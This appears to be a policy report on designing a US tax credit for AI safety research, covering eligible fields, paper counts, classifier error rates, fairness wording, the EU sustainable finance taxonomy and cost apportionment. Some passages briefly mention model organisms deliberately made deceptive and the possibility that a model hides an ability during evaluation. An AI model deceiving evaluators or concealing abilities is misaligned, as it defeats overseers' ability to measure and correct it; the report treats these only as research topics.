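An exclusion list also can't work alone, because capabilities research that its drafters didn't foresee would remain eligible. The law would still need a list of work that qualifies. If a project appeared to fit both lists, the tax authority could ask for safety and capability scores from before and after the work.

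## Which fields of research should the credit cover?

Existing lists of AI safety research include alignment, robustness and interpretability, and nearly all include evaluation. A safety credit should cover those four fields. Only some lists include bias, privacy, governance and how people work with AI systems. Of these, research into errors that harm some groups of people more than others is the strongest candidate for the credit, provided that the law describes the errors and avoids the word "fairness". Any of the fields above can also contain capabilities research, so the field alone can't always determine whether a claim qualifies.

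### The eight areas in the American proposal

The memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation describes each of its eight areas in a line:

- **AI governance:** oversight frameworks and risk management practices
- **AI security:** protection against unauthorised access and adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail
- **AI safety:** robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- **Bias and fairness:** ways to identify and reduce discriminatory outcomes
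- **AI alignment:** making systems act in line with human values
- **Transparency:** interpretability and explainability
- **Data privacy:** methods that preserve privacy
- **Human-AI collaboration:** effective ways for people and AI to interact

"AI safety" is only one of the memo's eight research areas, and the memo uses the term much more narrowly than usual. The list omits evaluation, even though the memo cites OpenAI's reportedly rushed testing of GPT-4o as an example of a safety failure. A developer could claim some tests as risk management or robustness research. But a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon measures an ability, so it doesn't fit either area well. Congress could fix this by adding evaluation as a ninth area.

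### Where the lists agree

Researchers have drawn up other lists, mostly to count papers, and the purpose of each list explains much of what it includes. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, wanted to know what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were doing about large-scale accidents and misuse. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies with six universities and were especially interested in harm from products already on sale. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wanted a definition broad enough to cover most plausible meanings of AI safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, counted papers at three large machine-learning conferences and put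 ethics and fairness in a separate category.

| Field | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Delaney and colleagues | ETO | Strauss and colleagues | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Not named | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
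| Security | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Governance | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and fairness | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | No | Mostly no | Yes | No |
| Human-AI collaboration | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

An earlier CSET study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), covered nearly the same core fields: robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what people want it to do).

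International agreement is less helpful for drawing a boundary. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which had more than 100 participants from 11 countries, combined research lists from Anthropic, OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. Its three categories are developing trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after release. The participants tried to include one another's topics and terminology, which is sensible for a document about priorities, but a tax law also has to exclude some research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has contributors from government bodies in Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, so a list based on it would at least have official support.

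### Popular fields and neglected ones

Basing the credit's list of fields on what companies already publish would be a mistake, because their papers are concentrated in a few fields. Delaney and colleagues found 80 relevant papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and placed each in the category that fitted it best. Improving human feedback, which includes RLHF, accounted for 39% of the papers, followed by interpretability at 24%, robustness at 13% and evaluation at 11%. This concentration is clear enough even though the figures are two years old and the first version of the review missed some papers because of a coding error.

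They then asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. RLHF does all three. In contrast, they found few or no papers in three fields and didn't expect companies' incentives to improve much:

- **Safety by design** looks for ways to build systems that are safe from the start, for example with a mathematical proof that they will behave in certain ways.
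- **Model organisms** are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise badly behaved, so that they can test safety methods on them.
- **Multi-agent safety** concerns risks from AI systems interacting with one another.

Together, these three fields made up 4% of the papers. A subsidy is also most likely to pay for extra research in these fields. They still appear small in newer figures. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 657 papers on interpretability from 2019 to 2026, but only 45 on multi-agent safety and five on model organisms. The true numbers are higher because that count leaves out preprints and workshop papers, where much safety research appears.

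A general term such as "alignment" would probably cover model organisms, but an examiner might hesitate to approve a claim for making a model lie. The law could name such fields as examples within a broader category. It could also pay a higher rate for them, though that would give claimants a reason to relabel other work, as a higher rate for basic research would.

### How large is AI safety research?

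Estimates of the field's size vary widely:

| Count | Papers searched | Papers included | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 55,794 conference papers, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 generative AI papers, 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 12.5% |

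The definition explains only part of the difference between the three counts. They also cover different years, and Strauss and colleagues looked only at generative AI research from leading institutions. The years matter a lot because the field has grown quickly. In the conference count, safety research rose from 0.3% of papers in 2019 to 8.3% in the part of 2026 that it covers, so ETO's 2% would probably be too low today.

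Applying different definitions to the same papers shows more clearly how much the definition matters. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They found 2,874 that used only the vocabulary of safety, 2,959 that used only the vocabulary of ethics, and 609 that used both. AI safety is therefore 2.8% of the papers if it means only the first group, 3.4% if it also includes the papers that used both vocabularies, and 6.3% if it includes all three groups.

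Including research on bias might not double the cost of a credit. An audit of a hiring tool may cost far less than a study that needs several training runs, and the companies that would claim the credit publish little research on bias. To estimate the cost, a budget office would need figures for developers' spending by field, which developers don't generally publish.

### How often do classifiers get it wrong?

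ETO used a machine-learning model to decide which articles were about safety. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of them, and the two sets of labels matched 75% of the time. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the finished model had a precision of 73.1%, so about 27 of every 100 articles it classified as safety research were not. Its recall was 79.8%, so it missed about 20 of every 100 articles that people had labelled as safety research.

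These errors matter less for a total than for a single paper. If the same rates held across all 45,000 articles, about 33,000 would be about safety, and the model would have missed another 8,000. The true total would be about 41,000, fairly close to the estimate. In a tax system the mistakes wouldn't cancel out, because developers wrongly refused the credit would appeal, while those wrongly given it would keep quiet.

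The 75% agreement between people is more worrying. Suppose Matrix divides $40 million equally among 40 projects. If two examiners disagreed about a quarter of them, $10 million of spending and $2.5 million of credit would depend on which examiner reviewed the claim. Examiners would see more than an abstract, so they might agree more often. But they would also deal with companies that have a financial interest in the answer, which ETO's staff did not.

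Keywords do worse. Roytburg and Miller tested 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms on papers they had already classified. The safety terms wrongly accepted 41.3% of unrelated papers, and the ethics terms wrongly accepted 56%. Some terms were too broad, such as "testing" and "validation" on the safety list, which appear in papers about almost anything. They then used a language model to check each paper's main topic, which removed nearly half of the papers that had passed the keyword search. Two people who reviewed 120 of the model's decisions agreed with 91% and 94% of them.

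That is much better than 75%, but the question was easier because the reviewers only had to decide whether a paper belonged to either safety or ethics, not which one. A law that covered both fields would likewise avoid many arguments about which one a project belongs to.

Tax examiners could use a keyword search to choose which claims to audit, but they shouldn't use one to approve claims, since a developer could add the right words. ETO's written definition would be more useful for drafting the credit than its classifier, because the definition requires safety to be the work's main subject. An otherwise unrelated project wouldn't qualify just because it includes a short impact assessment, and a general improvement in accuracy wouldn't qualify just because it happens to make a model more reliable.

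### Should social science count?

Section 41 excludes research in the social sciences, arts and humanities. Under Treasury's regulation, the social sciences include economics, business management and the behavioural sciences. The OECD's definition of research, by contrast, includes knowledge of "humankind, culture and society", and its Frascati Manual applies the same five criteria to the social sciences and humanities as to engineering.

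Three projects show what the US exclusion would do:

1. Engineers give a hiring tool thousands of pairs of job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. They find that it ranks some names lower and compare ways of retraining it.
2. Researchers ask 500 nurses to use a medical chatbot that sometimes recommends the wrong dose. Half the nurses see how confident the chatbot is, and the researchers measure whether this helps them catch the errors.
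3. Economists estimate how many call-centre jobs a new model will eliminate.

The first project is computer science and could pass the four-part test. The second is mainly a study of how nurses behave, so the exclusion would probably apply. Matrix could argue that it was testing the chatbot's interface, which is engineering, but an examiner could reasonably disagree. The third would not qualify. All three could count as research under the OECD's definition.

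Most technical research on bias would therefore remain eligible despite the US exclusion. The exclusion would mainly affect research on human-AI collaboration and governance, two of the eight areas in the American proposal. If Congress adopted that list but kept section 41's exclusions, it would name those areas as eligible but rule out much of the work in them.

The nurses' study deserves the credit because a chatbot that is accurate in the laboratory can still cause harm if people trust it when they shouldn't. Research of this kind also appears to be scarce. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "sycophancy", "persuasion" and "addictive", and found the equivalent of six papers from the five companies and 16 from the six universities, after dividing each paper among its co-authors. None covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, even though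 families had already sued Character.AI over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Companies may have studied these problems without publishing the results, so the search can't show how much they spent.

Dropping the exclusion altogether would go too far. A study of why people become attached to a chatbot can help a company prevent the attachment or encourage it, and product teams already have good reasons to pay for research that helps them encourage it. The law could instead allow research with human subjects when it tests how a particular AI system directly harms people or how to prevent that harm. The call-centre forecast would still be ineligible under this rule. ETO's definition similarly covers the direct effects of an AI system in use but not, for example, speculation that widespread AI might eventually destabilise certain governments.

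### Governance, privacy and defensive AI

ETO also divides governance research in a reasonable way. It includes research on practices that change how safely people build or use a system, but usually leaves out public policy, research agendas and arguments about what ethics requires. A developer could claim the credit for experiments on whether adding a second reviewer helps catch dangerous model outputs, but not for a paper on how Congress should regulate AI. Such a paper may be valuable, but the credit could end up subsidising lobbying.

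The case for covering privacy is weaker than its place among the eight areas suggests. A bank or hospital won't send its records to a model that might reveal them to strangers, so developers already have a commercial reason to protect data. Strauss and colleagues observed that Google DeepMind published a noticeable amount on privacy and security, and attributed this to the company's interest in selling its products through secure cloud services. But if thieves copied a dangerous model's weights, much of the damage would fall on people outside the company that developed it. A drafter could exclude privacy and still cover research on preventing such theft.

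Another disputed category is systemic safety, which means reducing risk by changing the setting in which AI operates. Britain's AI Security Institute was using the category in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Delaney and colleagues give the example of using AI to strengthen defences against cyberattacks by other AI. This could prevent serious harm, but companies can also sell it, and ETO excludes it because the AI is solving another field's problem. A safety credit should probably exclude it too, or any company selling AI security software could claim the credit.

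### From "discriminatory outcomes" to "comparable benefits"

The hardest choice is whether to include fairness. Americans for Responsible Innovation changed its wording on this. Its memo listed research on "discriminatory outcomes", but Haykel's later explanation described the same area as ways to ensure that all users enjoy "comparable benefits". The wording for the required safety framework changed in the same way, from "bias mitigation strategies" to strategies for the fair treatment of users.

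Haykel gave no reason, but a political one is plausible, since the group was hoping to persuade Republicans. In January 2025, President Trump had called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That July, after Haykel's explanation appeared, he signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directing agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is one of the agencies the memo suggested Treasury consult about definitions.

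The new wording differs from the old one in substance. When an employer uses a hiring tool, the employer is the user, but the tool might discriminate against applicants. A tool that wrongly rejected older applicants could benefit every employer equally, so research to fix it might not qualify under Haykel's wording. Making a chatbot as fluent in Welsh as in English might qualify, because it would give users more comparable benefits. That work is worthwhile, but it looks a lot like ordinary product development.

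### The case for including fairness

People are already suffering the harms that fairness research addresses. Strauss and colleagues point to reports of biased AI in medical triage, hiring and credit scoring. Roytburg and Miller describe a common complaint among ethics researchers, which they call the distraction argument. The complaint is that money and talent spent on unlikely future catastrophes cannot go to helping people whom AI is harming now, often members of marginalised groups. A credit that covered only research on catastrophic risks would add to that imbalance.

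Fairness and safety researchers also work on some of the same faults. Delaney and colleagues have no fairness category, but their first example of poor robustness would count as bias in another list. It is a facial recognition system that is less accurate for people of colour because its training data included too few of them. Interpretability researchers have found internal patterns in a language model that correspond to bias, deception and unsafe code, so a developer could use the same method to look for all three.

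The research communities are more separate than the problems they study. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traces the division to the fields' different origins. AI safety grew out of fears of losing control of advanced systems, while fair machine learning grew out of concern about biased decisions and discrimination law. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 69,290 papers, examines whether abstracts describe harm to people in the language of safety or of ethics.

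Yet 51% of researchers with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection used both vocabularies. If a credit covered safety but not fairness, developers would have to account separately for the time those researchers spent on each, and would face the same record-keeping problems as the shipbuilder in *Little Sandy Coal*.

### The case against

Critics of a broad credit worry that it would become too diluted to reduce the most serious risks. An uncapped credit has no fixed budget, so a dollar for fairness research doesn't directly take one from alignment research, but a company can still shift its own spending from alignment to fairness. Suppose Matrix spends $30 million on alignment and $5 million on fairness one year, then $28 million and $12 million the next. Its total rises from $35 million to $40 million, which meets the American proposal's condition that spending must grow,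 so it could collect a $10 million credit despite cutting its alignment research.

Roytburg and Miller also describe a scoping argument that ethics research often produces recommendations too vague for engineers to use. An engineer can't tell from a call for "justice" how to change a training run, and an examiner couldn't easily check whether a project had advanced justice. This is a fair criticism of some research but not of the hiring experiment, which measures a specific error and tests ways to reduce it.

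Even precise definitions of fairness can conflict, as Dean and colleagues note. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 from the first group and 30 from the second are qualified. A perfectly accurate tool would accept only the qualified applicants, so the two groups would have equal error rates but different acceptance rates. To accept 40 from each group, the tool would have to reject ten qualified people from the first and accept ten unqualified people from the second. A tax law shouldn't choose between these standards, but it could pay for research on either if the developer stated which error or disparity it was trying to reduce.

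The most common objection is that companies have reasons to do this work anyway. A chatbot that insults customers is bad for business, and employers and lenders face lawsuits if their software discriminates. Delaney and colleagues found that RLHF helps a company's reputation partly by preventing offensive answers.

By contrast, Strauss and colleagues concluded from the publication record that only academics now research ethics and bias. That may be a little too strong, because their charts omit categories with very few papers, and companies may keep such work private. But they explain convincingly that detailed records of how a product treats different groups can become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives companies a reason not to study the issue closely.

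Companies have strong reasons to stop a chatbot from using a slur, because any user can screenshot it and post it online. They have weaker reasons to check whether a triage system slightly underestimates pain in one group of patients, because nobody may notice the error until someone runs a careful study. The credit would do more good by supporting research on less visible errors like this one.

### Wording that could work

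A drafter could avoid much of the dispute by describing the fault. Strauss and colleagues describe systematic, unjustified errors or disparities that correlate with traits such as race, gender, income, age, language and geography. A law based on that description would cover job applicants and patients as well as users. It would also be easier to defend in Congress than a law that referred to "fairness", because it would apply equally to a model that underestimated the symptoms of rural patients and one that underestimated those of black patients.

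Using the word "bias" without defining it would be risky, because one administration could read it as racial discrimination and the next as political slant. A developer planning a five-year research programme wouldn't know which reading would apply when it claimed the credit. If Congress wants political slant to count, it should say so. Otherwise, tuning a chatbot's opinions to win a government contract could qualify as safety research.

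The law could prevent dilution by applying any spending condition separately to research on disparities and to the rest of the list. In the example above, Matrix would then earn the credit on its $12 million of fairness research but not on its $28 million of alignment research, because its alignment spending had fallen.

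## Could the EU's sustainable finance taxonomy serve as a model for an eligibility list?

The EU's taxonomy is a good model for the structure of an eligibility list but a poor one for its level of detail. The taxonomy legally defines which business activities count as environmentally sustainable. To qualify, an activity must help with one environmental goal without seriously harming others. A safety credit could similarly exclude safety work that makes models more dangerous. But companies have struggled to prove that they meet the taxonomy's detailed criteria, and the latest revision will take more than two years from consultation to application.

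### How the taxonomy works

The European Union created the taxonomy in 2020, through Regulation 2020/852, to steer investment towards greener activities. It isn't a tax break. Large companies report how much of their turnover and spending is "aligned", meaning that it comes from activities that meet four conditions:

- The activity contributes substantially to at least one of six objectives: limiting climate change, adapting to it, protecting water and marine resources, reusing and recycling materials, preventing pollution, and protecting biodiversity.
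- It does no significant harm to any of these objectives.
- The company meets minimum safeguards, which are procedures based on international guidelines for human rights and responsible business.
- The activity meets technical screening criteria, the detailed tests that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, writes for each activity.

The Commission sets the criteria in "delegated acts". These take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within four months, or six if either asks for more time. The criteria must rest on conclusive scientific evidence, be easy to verify and include numerical thresholds where possible.

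The regulation also has special categories for enabling and transitional activities. An enabling activity directly helps other activities contribute to environmental goals, as making wind turbines helps power companies cut emissions. A transitional activity still pollutes but has no feasible low-carbon alternative. It must match the best performance in its sector without holding back cleaner alternatives or locking in polluting equipment, and the Commission must review the criteria for transitional activities at least every three years.

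### The same conditions for AI safety

A safety credit could replace the taxonomy's six environmental objectives with a short list of harms to reduce, such as misuse, loss of human control, theft of a model's weights, and systematic errors that hurt particular groups. Each field of research on the eligibility list would need screening criteria.

The no-harm condition would exclude projects that reduce one danger while increasing another. Suppose Matrix trains a model on advanced virology so that it recognises dangerous requests more reliably. The model refuses more of them, but it also gives more expert help to anyone who gets past the refusals. The condition would be narrower than a test of general capability, because a project that made a model better at French grammar would still pass.

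Minimum safeguards would apply to the company instead of the project. One such safeguard could be the safety framework that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to maintain. Without a condition like this, a developer could claim the credit for an excellent study of deception while leaving its most dangerous model poorly guarded.

Interpretability and evaluation would mostly count as enabling work. Finding the internal pattern behind a false answer doesn't make a model safer until someone uses the finding to catch or prevent such answers. The regulation requires enabling activities to have a substantial positive impact of their own, and a safety credit should have an equally strict test.

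The transitional category would be riskier to copy. It could cover a filter that blocks dangerous answers, since nobody yet knows how to train a model that never gives them. But a developer could also argue that training its new model should qualify because the model is the safest in the industry and no safer alternative is equally useful. If that argument were accepted, the credit would cover capabilities research. A drafter could instead list filters by name and leave the category out.

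### A sample entry for interpretability

An entry might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Activity | Research into how an AI model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Training a new general-purpose model and altering a model to cut its running costs don't qualify. |
| Objective | The work helps people to detect or prevent a harmful behaviour that the developer names before the project starts. |
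| Contribution | The developer tests its method on at least 200 new cases in which it already knows whether the behaviour is present. It reports how many the method classifies correctly, and how many a method that reads only the model's answers gets right. |
| No significant harm | If the project alters a model, the developer tests the model before and after for its ability to help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The cost of the alteration doesn't qualify if any score rises by more than two percentage points. |
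| Review | The criteria expire after 18 months unless the government renews them. |

Suppose Matrix builds a detector for flattery. A method that uses only the model's answers classifies 150 of the 200 cases correctly, and the detector gets 172 right. The study qualifies, and it would have qualified even if the detector had got only 140 right, because the entry requires a proper test but doesn't require the detector to succeed. Matrix then uses its findings to retrain the model, and the model's score on the biological weapons test rises from 30% to 36%. The study keeps its credit, but the retraining doesn't get one.

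The two-point limit would be hard to apply. On a test with 200 questions, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so even Matrix's increase might be partly due to chance. The government would have to require much larger or repeated tests, or set a looser limit that allowed more dangerous work through.

The entry would also exclude some useful research. Researchers doing exploratory work may not be able to name a harmful behaviour in advance, so the law might instead accept a written hypothesis and an experiment that could disprove it. Model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, might fail the no-harm condition. They would need an exception that applies only if the developer isolates them and never releases them.

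### Which criteria could a government write today?

| Work | What a criterion could measure now | What has no accepted measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | The share of attacks it resists and of harmless requests it answers | Resistance to attacks nobody has thought of |
| Protecting weights | How many employees can copy them, and whether hired attackers get in | The chance that a foreign government could steal them |
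| Evaluation | Whether the developer ran the agreed tests and reported every result | Whether the model hid an ability |
| Interpretability | Accuracy at finding behaviours that researchers planted | Whether an explanation of the model is complete |
| No significant harm | Changes in scores on tests of dangerous abilities | How much a higher score increases the real danger |

The middle column is enough to begin with, but it mostly measures proxies for safety. For example, a detector that finds planted flattery may miss flattery that arose in ordinary training.

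Where no threshold exists, an eligibility list could require a process, as the EU's criteria for climate adaptation do. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2139*, a draft from March 2026, describes the no-harm criteria for adaptation as a process that every kind of activity can follow. Mondaq's *EU Taxonomy Overhaul* lists its four steps: screen the activity for climate hazards, assess any serious risk, plan how to reduce it, and carry out the plan. New activities must carry out the plan before they start operating.

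An AI developer could similarly check which dangerous abilities a project might increase, assess those risks, plan precautions and put them in place before the research begins. This process would suit work that no existing test covers, but it is weaker than a measured limit because a company can complete every step and still misjudge the danger.

### What happened when companies used the taxonomy

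Companies have made €1.2 trillion of capital investment aligned with the taxonomy since 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny*. The 2025 figure was more than €320 billion, and energy made up the largest part (The Brussels Times' *EU reports €1.2 trillion in sustainable finance as energy leads investments*). These totals don't show what share of all investment was aligned, or how much of the aligned investment companies would have made without the taxonomy.

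The shares of aligned activity that companies report are also misleadingly low. According to *EU förenklar taxonomin*, an article in the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling, the Commission found that companies reported considerably lower shares because they couldn't prove that they met every criterion. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/73* (2026) acknowledges that failing to prove even one no-harm criterion disqualifies an activity. If a developer had to prove ten criteria and had an independent 95% chance of proving each, it would have about a 60% chance of proving them all.

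Some of the taxonomy's criteria required information that companies didn't have. Under one group of chemical rules, companies had to screen their products for a very large number of substances, but suppliers weren't legally required to disclose all of them in finished goods. The Commission removed those rules. A developer that builds on another company's model would have the same difficulty if a criterion for the tax credit depended on how that company had trained the model.

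The EU began simplifying the system in 2025. Under rules that took effect in January 2026, companies needn't assess activities that together make up less than 10% of their turnover, capital spending or operating spending. According to Mondaq's *Omnibus Update*, the changes cut the number of required data points by 64% for non-financial companies and 89% for financial ones. A separate law limits mandatory reporting to companies with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees.

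The savings may be smaller than they look. Andreas Gruber, head of sustainability at the German bank DKB, complained that although the Commission had deleted fields, the remaining ones required exactly the same calculations (Haufe's *EU-Taxonomie-Änderungen in Kraft getreten* (2026)). A short claim form for a safety credit wouldn't help much either if each answer required a month of testing.

In November 2026 the Commission adopted a broader revision of the taxonomy's criteria. It lets companies use existing environmental permits to show that they meet some of the water criteria, and submit independent certificates as supporting evidence but not as proof of alignment with the taxonomy. A safety credit could similarly accept test reports that a developer had already prepared for its own release decisions.

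The revision also deletes the entries for making medicines and their active ingredients. Drug companies said that requirements on biodegradability and substitute ingredients conflicted with the quality and effectiveness of their medicines. The Commission concluded that without those requirements, the entries would reward what the industry already did, so it removed them. AI criteria could also be too strict or too weak. If a model had to refuse every question about pathogens, it couldn't help doctors treat infections. If it had to refuse only the most obvious requests for a weapon, developers would get the credit for standard practice.

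### Gas, nuclear power and private jets

The taxonomy's best-known dispute was over the Commission's decision in 2022 to include some gas and nuclear power. Enerdata's *EU court upholds nuclear and gas green label, rejects Austria's challenge* reports that the Commission was under pressure from countries including France, Poland and Romania. SpaceDaily reported that it overrode protests from green campaigners and dissent among its own members. Austria challenged the decision in court.

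The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), the General Court found that the Commission could treat nuclear power as having almost no greenhouse gas emissions, and could conclude that renewables couldn't yet meet demand continuously and reliably on a sufficient scale. The court also accepted cutting emissions in stages. EREF (2025), a renewable energy federation, called the ruling "a blank cheque for gas and nuclear" and objected that the Commission could make such political choices through delegated acts.

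When the Commission added aircraft manufacturing to the taxonomy, it left out private and business jets, and the manufacturer Dassault Aviation sued. In June 2026 the General Court annulled the entire section on making aircraft. As Mondaq's *European Court of Justice Rules on Taxonomy Criteria* explains, the Commission had relied on emissions per passenger-kilometre, which measure how people use aircraft, not how companies make them. It had also ignored the jets' ability to run on sustainable fuel, although it took this into account for airliners. The Commission decided not to appeal and is rewriting the section (Eunews' *Private jets and sustainability* (2026)).

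These rulings don't bind American courts, but they suggest where a safety credit would be vulnerable. Developers would lobby to have profitable work listed, and those left out might sue. If a regulator excluded an interpretability method because engineers might later use it to make models cheaper, it would be judging research by its later use, much as the Commission judged jets. If Congress wants later uses to count, it should say so in the statute. The statute should also let courts uphold or strike down each exclusion separately, so that one bad exclusion doesn't take a whole field off the list.

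### Keeping the list current

The EU has been slow to write and revise its criteria. The regulation required the first climate criteria by the end of 2020, but the Commission didn't adopt them until June 2021. The criteria for water were due by the end of 2021 and arrived in June 2023. For the latest revision, the Commission began consulting companies in September 2025, planned to finish by summer 2026 and adopted the new criteria in late November 2026. They apply from January 2028 if neither Parliament nor the Council objects.

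Some of the delay came from the evidence the Commission received. The Commission drew 431 submissions with its request for comments and held 11 meetings with companies and other interested groups, but many participants found it hard to turn their complaints into precise proposals. AI developers might do better because they can run an experiment in days. But their evidence goes out of date faster, so a criterion based on benchmark results like those of Ren and colleagues could become obsolete before it took effect.

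Tax laws with simpler lists are easier to update. South Korea's finance ministry can issue rules to adjust support related to the country's research credit, and the House bill on fentanyl and other drugs would let federal authorities add to its list. But the official guide to the Korean credit lists AI as a whole and doesn't appear to single out safe or trustworthy AI.

A list of names works better for drugs than for safety research. A chemist can tell whether a study was about fentanyl, but no such test exists for "alignment". Korean officials could add AI to their list without deciding whether any particular project made AI safer. But a safety credit would need some screening criteria, even though they would slow changes.

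A drafter could separate the rules by how often they need to change. Congress would write the harms to reduce and the no-harm condition into the statute, Treasury would list the fields by regulation, and a technical agency would update the tests every year. A project could keep its original tests for two years so that the developer could plan its spending. That two-year period should not apply to tests for dangerous abilities, because an outdated test could miss a danger introduced by a new model.

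Researchers will also invent methods that aren't on the list. The EU has let companies and others propose new activities for its taxonomy since 2023, but the Commission added none in its 2026 revision. A safety credit could instead require the agency to answer each proposal within 90 days and let it add a method provisionally for a year, with a cap on how much each developer could claim for that method.

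## How should a project that serves both safety and capabilities be divided?

A safety credit should count the full cost of safety-only work, plus a small fixed share of any costs shared by safety and capabilities work. Tax law already has several methods of apportionment, which means dividing a project's cost between eligible and ineligible work. For the same $80 million project, five possible methods give credits ranging from nothing to $6.7 million. The method that best matches the purpose of a safety credit counts only what safety added to the project's cost, but it is the hardest to audit.

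### Shrinking back to the part that qualifies

Under the US shrink-back rule, a company first applies the four-part test to a whole business component. If the component fails, the company tests the component's most significant part, then smaller parts, until one passes or the most basic element fails. In an example from the eCFR, a company develops a new carburettor and modifies an existing motorcycle engine to fit it. The carburettor may qualify even if the engine as a whole doesn't.

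In another example, a manufacturer installs a standard business system and spends most of its money choosing among the vendor's templates, which isn't research. But its experiments with new software to keep data synchronised between the old and new systems can qualify. The rule works only in the company's favour, because the IRS can't use it to exclude part of a project that passes as a whole.

A safety credit could use shrink-back to let developers claim for the qualifying part of a mixed project. If a developer's post-training, the later training that shapes how a model answers, didn't qualify as a whole, the developer could still claim for a separate set of experiments on refusals. But shrink-back divides a product into parts, and a single training run that covers both refusals and coding may have no part that covers only refusals. In that case, the cost of the run would remain ineligible.

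### Rounding up wages

Under the IRS's 1989 regulation *Qualified research expenses*, a company multiplies an employee's annual wages by the share of her working time spent on qualifying research, unless it can show that another method is more appropriate. If the share reaches 80%, all of her wages count. Direct supervision and support are eligible too, so a machinist who makes a part for an experiment qualifies, but a payroll clerk or a senior manager doesn't.

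The 80% rule creates a cliff. If a safety researcher earns $500,000, spending 79% of her time on qualifying work adds $395,000 to the claim, while spending 80% adds the full $500,000. With a 25% credit, that one-point difference increases the credit by $26,250.

A developer could take advantage of this by rearranging its staff's duties. If ten such researchers each spend 64% of their time on safety, $3.2 million of their wages count. If eight of them spend 80% and the other two spend none, the team does the same amount of safety work but $4 million counts. Treasury does bar companies from using the rounded-up wages to show that at least 80% of a project's research was experimentation.

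Britain once had a similar rule for research staff, and it also excluded anyone who spent less than 20% of their time on research. A 2003 law repealed both rules. The *Corporation Tax Act 2009* still had the lower cut-off for a tax relief on cleaning up polluted land, and under *Remediation of contaminated or derelict land* (2010) a company counted all the pay of anyone who spent more than 80% of their time on the clean-up. For research, British companies now claim the share of pay that matches the time each employee actually spends on it. The government's guidance, *Check what Research and Development (R&D) costs you can claim*, gives the example of an employee who spends 90% of her time on research, for whom the company claims 90% of her salary.

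A safety credit should follow the current British rule. Rounding up saves little paperwork, because a company still needs time records to prove that an employee reached 80%.

### A fixed 25% share

Under Treasury's rule for software with both internal and external users, a company can count 25% of the shared cost if it expects outsiders to account for at least 10% of the use. In one of Treasury's examples, a company spends $50,000 on research for such software. Half pays for a part that serves only outsiders, so that $25,000 counts. The other half pays for a part that serves both groups. The company expects outsiders to account for 15% of that part's processing time, so a quarter of the spending on it, or $6,250, also counts.

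This 25% rule is a safe harbour, so a company that meets its conditions doesn't have to justify the exact percentage. It gets 25% whether outsiders account for 15% of the use or 60%. That is arbitrary, but showing that the share is above 10% is easier than arguing over the right share. Companies can measure the share by processing time, data transferred or the number of screens that outsiders use.

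### "Just and reasonable" apportionment

Britain is more flexible. HMRC's *CIRD80370*, a practice note from the tax authority for its largest taxpayers, accepts any "just and reasonable" method that follows the facts of the case, such as dividing costs by head count or floor space. If examining every project would take too much work, a company can use a sample. It must agree the method with HMRC in advance and normally has to sample at least 15 projects with similar levels of research.

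This flexibility would suit AI, because floor space is not a useful measure for a training run and a developer could propose a better one. But two reasonable measures can produce very different safety shares. Suppose examples of refusals make up 10% of the data in a $50 million training run but account for 40% of the staff time spent preparing the data. Allocating the cost by number of examples attributes $5 million to safety, while allocating it by staff time attributes $20 million. At a 25% rate, the credit would be $1.25 million under the first measure and $5 million under the second.

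### Counting only the extra cost

US courts were stricter about research that a company does during ordinary production. Union Carbide ran three research projects at chemical plants in Louisiana in 1994 and 1995 while making products for sale. The company claimed the research credit for all the supplies that went into those products (Justia, *Union Carbide Corp. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, 2012). The Tax Court rejected the claim because Union Carbide would have bought the raw materials "regardless of whether" it was doing research, according to the opinion in Tax Notes. A federal appeals court agreed.

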